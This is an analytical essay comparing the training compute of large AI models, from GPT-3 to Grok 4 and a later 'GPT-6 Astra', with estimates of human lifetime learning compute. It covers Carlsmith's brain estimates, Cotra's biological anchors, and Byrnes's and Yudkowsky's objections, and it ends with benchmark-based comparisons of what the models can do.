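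Grok 4 would have used less compute than a person only if the brain needs more than 500 times the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lists several ways his estimate could be too low, and some of them would raise it that much. An average firing rate of 10 spikes per second, combined with his top figures for synapses and for FLOP per spike, gives 10^18 FLOP/s and a ratio of 0.5. Updating every synapse each millisecond takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, for a ratio between 5 and 0.5. Finer timing would lower the ratio further. Neurons in the owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and updating every synapse in a human brain that often would take 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s, for a ratio between 0.05 and 0.005. Carlsmith suspects that such precision is rare or comes from combining many less precise inputs. Eric Jonas, one of the experts he consulted, said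 that active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more compute than a neuron that simply adds up its inputs. Starting from 10^15 FLOP/s, an increase of more than 2.7 orders of magnitude would bring Grok 4's ratio below 1.

Carlsmith argues that the many routes to a high number are not independent, because complicated synapses and complicated dendrites probably go together. Having many routes therefore doesn't mean that one of them must be right. Some could also lead to a lower number, since his firing rate or synapse count, for example, could be too high as well as too low.

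### When the largest run passed a person

Each brain estimate gives a different date for the moment when the largest training run first used more compute than a human lifetime.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Training compute needed, FLOP | Approximate year | First run above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2017 or a little earlier | AlphaGo Master at the latest |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 2017 | AlphaGo Master |
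| 10^15 | 10^24 | 2021 or 2022 | A run between GPT-3 and PaLM, or PaLM itself |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 2025 | Grok 3 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 2026 at the earliest | Possibly GPT-6 Astra |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2031 or later | None yet |

The first two dates are for a program that could only play Go. If only language models count, the 10^14 date moves to 2020, when Meena and GPT-3 appeared. The 10^15 date is an interpolation. GPT-3 used about a third of the central human figure in 2020 and PaLM used 2.5 times that figure in 2022, so steady growth between the two would have reached it in 2021.

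The 2023 date is more certain than the estimate for GPT-4. Even if the second-hand reports are wrong and GPT-4 used less than 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2 reached that level later the same year, according to its developer. Epoch AI also estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from the end of that year, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The date for 10^17 depends on Grok 3, which Epoch AI identifies as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would have to be almost five times too high for Grok 3 to fall below that level.

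Nobody can yet say whether a training run has passed 10^27 FLOP, though Astra may have, at somewhere between 4 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, is about whether someone will release a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. A developer's statement will settle the question if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate will. A model must pass the same threshold to exceed the lifetime learning compute of a person whose brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s, so the answer will also help date the crossing for that row.

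How many years an order of magnitude represents depends on how fast training runs are growing. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used for the leading models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 11 months. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for language models since 2020, it takes 17 months. If Astra used twice as much compute as Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier, a tenfold increase at that pace takes almost four years. Starting from 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, training runs would reach 10^30 FLOP in early 2031 at Epoch AI's rate and around 2038 at the slower pace from Grok 4 to Astra. Both dates are weak forecasts, because a run a thousand times the size of Astra's would need chips and power stations that nobody has built.

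The number of models above the human figure also depends on the brain estimate. At 10^16 FLOP/s, the human figure equals the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above that threshold by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated from early 2025 trends and forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. It forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP, the human figure at a brain estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s. Given Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models, the forecast for 10^26 FLOP now looks more doubtful than the one for 10^25 FLOP.

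### Which uncertainty matters most

The table shows how much each source of uncertainty changes Grok 4's ratio, which is 500 at the central estimates. Each row varies one source and holds the others fixed.

| What varies | Width in orders of magnitude | Grok 4's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 4 | 5 to 50,000 |
| Training compute, if right within a factor of 10 | 2 | 50 to 5,000 |
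| Training compute, if right within a factor of 3 | 1 | 170 to 1,500 |
| Whether to count the cerebellum | at most 0.7 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Years and hours counted as learning | 0.6 | 500 to 2,100 |
| Higher energy use in childhood | 0.1 | 370 to 500 |

The brain estimate is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the ratio, and the table understates that uncertainty. Epoch AI's factors of 3 and 10 are 90% intervals, while Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude covers only about 60% of his probability, at least for a model with one unit per neuron. He puts 15% below 10^13 FLOP/s and 5% above 10^21, so his 90% interval would be more than eight orders of magnitude wide.

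Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that comes to 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. An estimate of 5 × 10^26 therefore implies 56% utilisation, somewhat above the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. At 30%, the total would be 2.7 × 10^26, still more than twice a person's compute at a brain estimate of 10^17. If the chip-hours are right, the two would be equal at 11% utilisation.

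The cerebellum row excludes the cerebellum from the brain estimate, since a language model doesn't need to walk or keep its balance. The cerebellum is important for movement and contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. A few people are born without one, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, though other researchers dispute this. If compute is proportional to the number of neurons, excluding the cerebellum removes 80% of the compute and raises the ratio fivefold. Carlsmith is sceptical of a cut that large, because the cerebellum has only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. On those measures, leaving it out hardly changes the ratio.

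At the central brain estimate, Grok 4's training compute is 2.7 orders of magnitude greater than human lifetime learning compute. Only a larger error could reverse the comparison. An error that large in the training compute is hard to believe, and changing the number of years counted would shift the ratio by far less. Some brain estimates are high enough to reverse the comparison, but they are outside Carlsmith's range.

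When the ratio is close to 1, smaller errors can change which total is larger. At a brain estimate of 10^16, GPT-4's ratio is 2.1, but if its training compute is overestimated threefold, the true ratio is 0.7. Changing the number of years counted would mostly raise the ratio, because 32 years is already a long count. At a brain estimate of 10^18, Grok 4 used half as much compute as a person. If only 15 years at 12 waking hours a day count as learning, the human total falls to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and Grok 4 used twice as much.

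### How likely the ratio is to be above 1

Carlsmith's probabilities give a rough estimate of the chance that a model's ratio is above 1, which is the chance that the brain needs less than the model's break-even figure. He gives 75% to values below 10^17 and 20% to values between 10^17 and 10^21. If that 20% is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 3.5 points of it fall below Grok 4's break-even figure of 5 × 10^17, so Grok 4's ratio has a 78% chance of being above 1.

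The same method gives a 37% chance for GPT-3, 51% for PaLM, 65% for GPT-4 and 80% for Astra. Each tenfold increase in training compute used to add about 15 points but now adds about five, because the larger runs already exceed most of the values Carlsmith finds believable. Errors in the training compute estimate have little effect for the same reason. The chance would fall to 76% if Grok 4 used a third of Epoch AI's estimate and rise to 81% if it used three times the estimate.

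The even spread is an assumption, since Carlsmith didn't say how his 20% was distributed. The chance that Grok 4's training compute exceeds a human lifetime's would be 95% if all of that 20% were just above 10^17 FLOP/s, and 75% if all of it were above 5 × 10^17. His report's headline conclusions, about 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s, leave even more open because they don't show how the probability between those figures divides at 5 × 10^17, the threshold that determines whether Grok 4 is above or below a human lifetime.

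The probabilities also apply only to a model that copies the brain's neurons and synapses one for one. If software could do the same tasks with less compute, every ratio in the first table would be higher. Carlsmith warns that his median isn't uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. Two people who agree on all the neuroscience could still report different ratios if one estimates the compute needed to copy the neurons and the other estimates the compute needed to do the same tasks.

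### Is the gap only a few orders of magnitude?

A lower brain estimate makes the gap larger. At 10^13 FLOP/s, Grok 4 used 50,000 times a person's compute, or 4.7 orders of magnitude more, and Astra may have used 100,000 times. GPT-4 is more than three orders of magnitude above a person. At 10^14 FLOP/s, which some AI researchers regard as a conservative upper bound for running a human-level mind, Grok 4 is still 3.7 orders of magnitude above.

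Under the central brain estimate, training Grok 4 took 2.7 orders of magnitude more compute than a person's lifetime learning, and training Astra took about three orders of magnitude more. By the same measure, GPT-3 used less compute than a person in 2020, but the largest training run grew by about three orders of magnitude over the next five years. Another few years of fivefold annual growth would take the gap past five orders of magnitude.

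With a high brain estimate, "a few orders of magnitude more than a person" is an exaggeration. At 10^17 FLOP/s, Grok 4 used five times as much compute as a person, and GPT-4 used less than a person. Around 10^18, the largest run and a human upbringing took about the same compute. At 10^21, the gap is again a few orders of magnitude (3.3 for Grok 4), but the person used more.

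## Arguments about how much more than a human a machine should need

Using the central estimate of the brain's compute, Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as a human upbringing. Whether that is wasteful depends on how much compute a machine should need to learn what a person learns. Published answers range from less than one human lifetime of compute to about 10^17 lifetimes.

### Cotra's factor of 1,000

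Cotra wanted to know how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Her Lifetime Anchor is the hypothesis that the answer is close to human lifetime compute, because the learning methods engineers design should be about as efficient as a child's brain. Even under this hypothesis she expected engineers to do somewhat worse than the brain, so she multiplied the human figure by a penalty with a median of 1,000:

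10^24 FLOP × 1,000 = 10^27 FLOP

She writes that she chose this factor "somewhat arbitrarily". It is the middle of a wide distribution, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side. If the hypothesis is true, she thinks there is a 50% chance that 1,000 lifetimes of compute would be enough.

She gives four reasons for such a large penalty. One is that machines need a lot of data, which she measures in subjective seconds, the time a person would take to get through the same material. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to about 10^11 subjective seconds at human reading speed, or 100 lifetimes. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000, yet none of these systems was close to transformative.

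These figures measure experience, not compute. GPT-3 processed 100 lifetimes of text with only a third of a lifetime's compute, because it used about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, about 300 times less than a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. AlphaStar used about 10^10 FLOP per subjective second. The systems of 2020 were small compared with a brain and trained for a very long subjective time.

Her next reason is that training compute grows faster than model size. Training compute is the FLOP a model uses per subjective second multiplied by the number of subjective seconds in its training. A bigger model uses more FLOP per subjective second, and it also needs more data because it has more parameters. A model ten times as large therefore takes roughly 100 times the compute to train. Cotra expected a transformative model to run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain estimate, so this effect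 could account for a factor of about 100.

The third reason is an analogy with other technologies. Paul Christiano briefly compared human-made artefacts with their natural counterparts and found that the artefacts tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thinks the brain's FLOP/s are analogous to running costs, and lifetime compute to manufacturing costs. Her factor of 1,000 is at the low end of the manufacturing range.

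Finally, babies may be born with knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like, that objects have edges, or what kinds of structure a language can have. Engineers would need some trial and error to build the same knowledge into a model, or the model would need extra training to learn it.

The reasons overlap. A model that computed at ten times the brain's rate and needed 100 lifetimes of data would use 1,000 times human lifetime compute. The size and data arguments could therefore account for the whole factor without the other two, though Cotra did not derive her number this way.

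The data argument also depends on what counts as data. In an online discussion, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, one participant assumed that the optic nerves carry 10 megabits a second. Over 30 years, excluding sleep, that comes to about 0.78 petabytes, or 157 trillion tokens at five bytes each, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3 trained on. Other participants objected that the brain discards most of what the eyes see, and that much of the rest is redundant. A child learns very little from looking at a bedroom wall for the thousandth time. Still, GPT-3 trained on no images, so comparing words alone leaves out most of what a child learns from.

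### Why she gave the anchor 5%

Cotra saw two ways the Lifetime Anchor could be true, and thought both unlikely. The first is that a transformative model could be much smaller than a brain, running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, and could learn from very short tasks of one to ten seconds each. With a trillion parameters and one ten-second example for each of them, training would take

10^12 FLOP/s × 10 s × 10^12 examples = 10^25 FLOP

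That is well below 10^27. But such a model would have to be far more efficient than the brain that natural selection produced, and important tasks may not come in ten-second pieces. Someone running a company, for example, gets useful feedback over months.

The second way is for a model the size of a brain to learn from far less data than current models need. Cotra's main estimate was that a transformative model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. At 10^16 FLOP/s, 10^27 FLOP is enough for 10^11 seconds of experience, or about a three-thousandth of a second per parameter. She knew of no plausible way to improve machine learning that much in the two to five years she allowed.

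She argued on economic grounds that the anchor made transformative AI too cheap. AlphaStar had cost around $1 million to train. Even with the factor of 1,000, the anchor implied a substantial chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model with less compute than AlphaStar used, and a large chance that it could have done so for $30 million to $1 billion. Many companies had the money and a strong motive to do this, but none had. The anchor also implied that the economy's growth rate might jump from 3% a year to 30% without passing through intermediate rates.

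She quantified the economic argument by ruling out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reducing the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10^28 FLOP.

The Lifetime Anchor is one of six hypotheses in her forecast. The last column of the table gives each median divided by 10^24 FLOP. A horizon is the length of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

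| Hypothesis | Main assumption | Median, FLOP | Weight | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning about as efficient as a child's | 10^28 | 5% | 10^4 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale model, about half a minute per example | 10^31 | 20% | 10^7 |
| Genome | Brain-scale compute, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 × 10^9 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale model, about nine hours per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 3 × 10^10 |
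| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale model, about a year per example | 10^38 | 15% | 10^14 |
| Evolution | A search as costly as natural selection | 10^41 | 10% | 10^17 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough. Cotra's weights put the middle of her forecast somewhere near the medium-horizon estimate, about 30 billion human lifetimes of compute, so she expected machines to need far more than 1,000 times as much compute as a human. People who quote the factor of 1,000 as her view of how inefficient machine learning is are citing a hypothesis she considered unlikely.

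All of these numbers apply to the methods of 2020. According to Epoch AI's summary of the framework, Cotra expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. A factor of 1,000 is about ten halvings, so eliminating the penalty at that rate would take 20 to 30 years.

### Byrnes's case for a factor below 1

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 with *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He argued that the penalty should be less than 1, meaning that a machine should eventually need less compute than a person. His argument is conditional. He assumes that

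- human intelligence comes mostly from a learning algorithm;
- this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep learning, and not just another design of neural network;
- people could understand it, although nobody yet knows how it works;
- researchers will eventually find it and use it to build transformative AI.

Byrnes says he doesn't exactly believe all this and offers no evidence for it in the essay. He wants to know what would follow if it were true.

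The same reasoning applies to the data argument. GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed many lifetimes of experience because of how deep learning works, and a machine running the brain's learning algorithm should need about as much experience as a brain. He doesn't reply separately to the argument that size counts twice, but his answer to a related point covers it. He sees no reason why a different kind of algorithm should follow deep learning's rules for how much data a model of a given size needs.

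His most original objection is to the comparison with manufactured goods. Carlsmith's estimate is in FLOP/s, a measure of computer chip performance, so it already includes the inefficiency of doing a neuron's work on hardware that wasn't designed for it. Adding a penalty because human-made things are worse than natural ones would count that inefficiency twice.

Byrnes illustrates this with electricity. On a supercomputer that performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP/s would take 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human technology is generally less efficient than biology would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense because the 200-kilowatt figure is already based on real human technology. A reader pointed out that his efficiency figure was about 1,000 times too low for modern AI chips, and Byrnes accepted the correction in an added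 note. With the reader's figure, the machine would need a few hundred watts. The logic of the example still holds, but much of the supposed gap in energy efficiency disappears.

The double-counting objection is right about hardware but less convincing about learning. Carlsmith estimated what a computer would need given the right software, so his figure includes nothing for worse software. If engineers' methods get less out of each hour of experience than a child's brain does, training needs more hours, and the brain estimate leaves out the compute for them. Byrnes can ignore this extra compute only because he assumes that engineers know the brain's algorithm. Cotra could accept everything he says about FLOP/s and still want a large penalty for the methods of 2020.

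His argument for a penalty below 1 starts from the same assumption. A computer that simulates neurons, which in turn run the brain's learning algorithm, has a penalty of exactly 1 by definition. Running the algorithm directly should take less compute. He imagines a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round in a loop. A simulation would track every neuron and connection, while a programmer could replace the whole circuit with one line of code that computes a sine wave. Chips also perform sequential steps about ten million times faster than neurons, which allows shortcuts that a brain can't use.

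The crab's stomach circuit is a real example of about that size, and it suggests some caution. A programmer who knew only its rhythm would write the sine wave and lose the circuit's ability to switch between modes. To get the saving Byrnes describes, an engineer has to know everything the circuit is for. This is hard to know for a learning algorithm, since small details might affect what a child can learn years later.

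Byrnes allows for some waste in early versions and expects the factor to fall well below 1 after a few years of optimisation. He thinks it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that widely used systems would be ready less than ten years after the discovery, and that training one would cost under $10 million. That price no longer looks surprising, since the estimates for Grok 4 imply a rate of about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, at which 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million.

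Byrnes also answers the argument that companies would already have trained such a model if it took so little compute. He says they couldn't use an algorithm that nobody had discovered. This works for his scenario but doesn't defend the Lifetime Anchor as Cotra defined it, because she asked about known methods. Both factors could be right, with deep learning needing 1,000 lifetimes of compute or more and a future method needing less than one, but no training run can test Byrnes's factor until somebody finds the algorithm.

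### The evolution anchor

Byrnes leaves out innate knowledge, saying that replying to some of Cotra's reasons would require too much neuroscience. Of Cotra's reasons, innate knowledge could change the human side of the comparison most. If evolution did part of the learning, then 10^24 FLOP covers only the last stage of a much longer training run, and the compute ratio greatly overstates how much more a machine uses.

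Cotra's evolution anchor takes this idea to its limit by counting the computation in every animal nervous system since the first neurons. She dates those to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Because tiny animals vastly outnumber large ones, she treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a small worm, with a nervous system worth about 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 of them alive at any time, the total is

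10^16 s × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Including humans does not change the estimate much. Seven billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10^25 from the worms, and humans did not exist for most of the period.

Cotra thinks 10^41 is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of what engineers would need. Natural selection did not minimize computation. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and animals could die young for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. AlphaStar's training run used about as much compute as evolution did in a hundredth of a second, yet AlphaStar plays a strategy game at a level far beyond the abilities of early jellyfish. Cotra kept the estimate at 10^41 partly for simplicity and partly to offset things she might have missed, such as the precursors of true neurons.

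*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the main criticisms. Several critics pointed out that a computer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Nuño Sempere's estimates for that run from 5 × 10^27 FLOP to 4 × 10^29 or more, too little to noticeably change the total of about 10^41, though simulating every molecule on Earth would take 10^60. Ege Erdil suggested raising the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude because people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence did evolve. If most planets like Earth never produce it, one planet's history understates the compute typically needed.

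Ahuja and Schmidt also estimated an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. They converted all the energy Earth has received from the Sun to FLOP at the efficiency of the human body, assuming that most natural processes are less efficient. The two figures are surprisingly close for such different methods, though both ultimately depend on an estimate of the brain's compute. The larger disagreement, from 10^40 to 10^60 FLOP, is over whether someone would have to copy only the animals' nervous systems or the planet they evolved on.

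### Pretraining or search

Whether any of this compute counts on the human side of the ratio depends on what evolution contributed to a newborn's brain, on which there are two common views.

The first argument is that evolution pretrained the brain, much as a developer pretrains a language model. In the discussion about human training data, one participant suggested that evolution gives each person a foundation model, which experience then fine-tunes. As evidence, the participant said that the folds of the cortex and their connections to the senses are much the same in everyone, so most people end up with similar abilities in similar parts of the brain.

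Byrnes argued for the second view in the same discussion. He thinks evolution is closer to a search over network designs, settings and reward functions, which determine the outcomes a learner treats as good. On his account, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out untrained, while the hypothalamus and brainstem are fixed machinery that doesn't learn. He compares the brainstem's vomiting reflex to a thermostat because it responds to certain inputs but holds no knowledge of the kind a person acquires.

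His example for the cortex is a convolutional network, a design for processing images in which the same small filter scans every part of the picture. A plain network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. Trained on the same pictures, the two will learn to do different things, because each design strongly limits what the network can easily learn. But choosing a convolutional design isn't pretraining, since its parameters can all still start at random values. The participant who had proposed the pretraining view accepted that evolution does not supply working synaptic weights, and said that "pretraining" had been the wrong word.

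### What the genome can hold

The size of the human genome is a good test of both views. The genome has about three billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair takes one of four values, which is two bits, so the whole genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes.

Storing an adult brain's synaptic weights at one byte per synapse would take at least 100,000 times as many bytes as the genome contains. Even GPT-3 has over 200 times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Only part of the genome shapes the brain, and a still smaller part distinguishes people from chimpanzees. People therefore can't inherit a trained brain in the way that a company can pass on a trained model, by copying its weights.

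A learning algorithm, a wiring plan and a set of drives could easily fit in the genome's 750 megabytes, which is why Byrnes compares the genome to a machine learning program's code and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. The genome is also large enough for much of the innate knowledge on Cotra's list. A preference for face-like shapes or a tendency to divide a scene into objects might need only a short description. If so, a model starts with a limited disadvantage, and a modest amount of extra training could make up for it.

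The genome argument limits only how much information evolution passed on. Finding that information could still have taken an enormous amount of compute, because a short program can be very hard to discover. Someone who holds the search view can therefore accept the 10^41 FLOP and count it as compute used to design the learner. The AI equivalent is the compute used in experiments before a training run, which the usual count of training compute leaves out, just as lifetime learning compute leaves out evolution. On that basis it is fair to compare one upbringing with one training run, and evolution with the history of AI research. The estimated $9 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025 would buy about 10^28 FLOP, so AI research still seems to use far less compute than evolution did.

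Cotra's genome anchor uses the genome differently. It imagines a model that computes at brain scale but has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, and assumes that its training data grows with its parameter count. Cotra doubts that researchers could build such a model soon, because each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. A programmer would also need to understand a great deal about how genes build a brain.

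She also tests the idea on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. Suppose that a model with a tenth of a mouse's brainpower, about 10^11 FLOP/s, could learn to learn new video games as fast as a person does, and that it needed one hour-long example for each of its 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. Training would then take

10^11 FLOP/s × 3,600 s × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is slightly less than GPT-3 used, and she puts the cost at $2.25 million. By 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn new games this quickly, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. The test assumes that researchers would have known how to build such a compact model, so it is better evidence about the methods of 2020 than about how much information a mind needs.

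### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI since the 1990s, thinks it is a mistake to infer a machine's needs from a brain's. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Cotra's employer and others, is mainly an attack on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but its central argument applies to any such inference.

Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers will use computation as differently as they use energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw that much power, because everyone knows that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. In his view, comparing them in FLOP seems more reasonable only because people know less about how the brain computes than about how it uses energy.

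Yudkowsky's historical example is Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain at 10^13 operations per second, predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI to follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the compute required depends on how much people know about building minds, and that nobody can graph that knowledge or how much compute each level of it would save.

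He is nonetheless confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain uses, which puts him close to Byrnes. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can involve only about 100 sequential steps. Brains make up for this by doing a huge number of things in parallel, and a fast chip can imitate parallel work much more easily than a slow, parallel system can imitate sequential work. He also estimates that the brain's computation uses half a million times more energy than the physical minimum. This is weaker evidence than the argument from speed, because it shows only that neurons are inefficient hardware, which can still run an efficient algorithm.

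If people insist on biological anchors, he suggests using two: the compute used by evolution, which he puts at 10^43 operations, and the compute needed to run one brain. Someone who knew nothing about intelligence could still produce it by repeating evolution, given enough compute. Every advance in knowledge moves the requirement towards that of a single brain. He thinks gradient descent, the method of adjusting parameters used in deep learning, has already lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude. He calls both anchors bad and offers them mainly to show that the requirement is falling.

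The comparison with watts fails in one important respect. A computer running a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain could do anything the brain does, and Carlsmith's method estimates how many FLOP/s that would take. Nothing similar guarantees that any computer could do the same work on 20 watts. The brain estimate is therefore informative about how much compute would be enough for at least one machine design, however clumsy, although Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't show when anyone will know how to build such a machine.

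Epoch AI argues that Cotra's forecast as a whole can serve as a soft upper limit on the date of transformative AI. The forecast estimates when training one giant model will become affordable, but this is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, and someone may find a cheaper method first. Under this reading, the large numbers in her table estimate how much compute would be enough if researchers discovered nothing much better, without describing how a machine will actually learn.

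Yudkowsky anticipated this reply, arguing that a brute-force method sets an upper limit only if it works. He suspected that the GPT design, even at the scale of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He also disputed that better methods steadily reduce the compute required. If they halved it every two or three years, they would have cut it about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021, and researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute could have matched the AI of 2021. They couldn't have, because nobody in 2006 knew how to train networks with more than a few layers, and extra chips would not have helped.

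The argument about 2006 is a strong one against any smooth conversion of knowledge into FLOP, though Cotra partly allowed for it. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she distinguishes gradual efficiency gains from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible. The prediction about GPT-3 has held up less well. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds that larger models have kept improving in mostly predictable ways, and that the shift to a new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected had not happened by 2026. It could still happen, and if the new method resembled the one Byrnes imagines, Cotra's factor of 1,000 would be far too high for it.

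## What models trained on more than a human's compute can do

Cotra, Byrnes and Yudkowsky made their arguments in 2020 and 2021, before dozens of models had passed the central estimate of human lifetime compute. The abilities of those models are the best evidence so far on who was right, though this evidence supports more than one conclusion.

### Efficiency needs a matched ability

The ratio of a model's training compute to a human's lifetime learning compute measures their relative learning efficiency only if both end up with the same abilities. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the compute of a human upbringing. If Grok 4 could do exactly what a 32-year-old professional can do, people would learn about 500 times as efficiently as xAI's methods. If it could do less, the gap would be wider, because xAI would need more compute to match the professional. If it could do more, the gap would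 be narrower, because a smaller training run would have been enough.

Real models are better than people at some things and worse at others, so 500 is too high for some abilities and too low for others. A clean measurement would require finding the smallest training run that reaches a person's level at a single ability, then comparing its compute with what the person used to learn that ability. Developers rarely look for the smallest run, and nobody can isolate how much of a person's compute went to learning one ability.

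### What the models of 2025 and 2026 can do

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty number, and assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve that passes 50% where the two numbers are equal. They then compared the scale with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, timed on skilled people, that a model completes about half the time. The two measures agreed well, and the best fit was

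time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The table applies this formula to their capability scores and sets the results beside training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Year | Training compute, human lifetimes | Capability score | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 21 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 64, perhaps several times more | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
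| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 34 | 2.22 | 37 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 150 | 2.26 | 43 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 500 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | probably fewer than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

GPT-5 has the highest score in the table, but Grok 4 had by far the largest training run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates differences in efficiency by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5. GPT-5 does better on several benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions, though it was probably trained with less compute. Part of its advantage comes from the extra compute it uses when answering, which isn't counted as training compute.

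GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, while skilled people can also finish projects that take months. Models have since become able to do longer tasks. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through those that take hours, and were about to reach those that take a day. By that measure, models with hundreds of lifetimes of training compute still fell short of an ordinary employee on long work, even if they did short work faster and better.

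In 2025 Byrnes proposed a harder test, pointing out that people can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, and that no AI was close to doing so without human help. One reader objected that hardly any individual can do this either, since most people have a manager who sets their tasks and keeps the larger project on track. But Byrnes was asking whether groups of models could found companies without help from another species, as groups of people do.

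Ability is also uneven within a single model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 had 167. The index compares models only with one another, so these scores don't show that a model equals a person. Judgements about particular skills go out of date quickly. In mid-2025 someone who works with mathematics complained, from impression rather than measurement, that OpenAI's o3 got more than 95% of nontrivial proofs wrong. Astra set its mathematics record little more than a year later.

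### Breadth of knowledge

A 12-year-old has heard or read something like 100 million words, and an adult perhaps a billion tokens' worth. Leading open models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, at least 15,000 times the adult figure. As a result, they can answer questions about tax law, Latin and organic chemistry, which no one person can do.

It is unclear how many people a model should be compared with. Suppose a model took 500 lifetimes of compute to train and knows what 500 specialists know between them. It looks 500 times less efficient than any one specialist, and as efficient as all 500 together. But each specialist had to learn to read and do arithmetic, while the model had to learn these things only once. If each specialist spent 24 of their 32 years learning the same things as the others, a single learner could cover everything in 24 + 500 × 8 = 4,024 years, or 126 lifetimes. The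 model would then be about four times less efficient than that learner.

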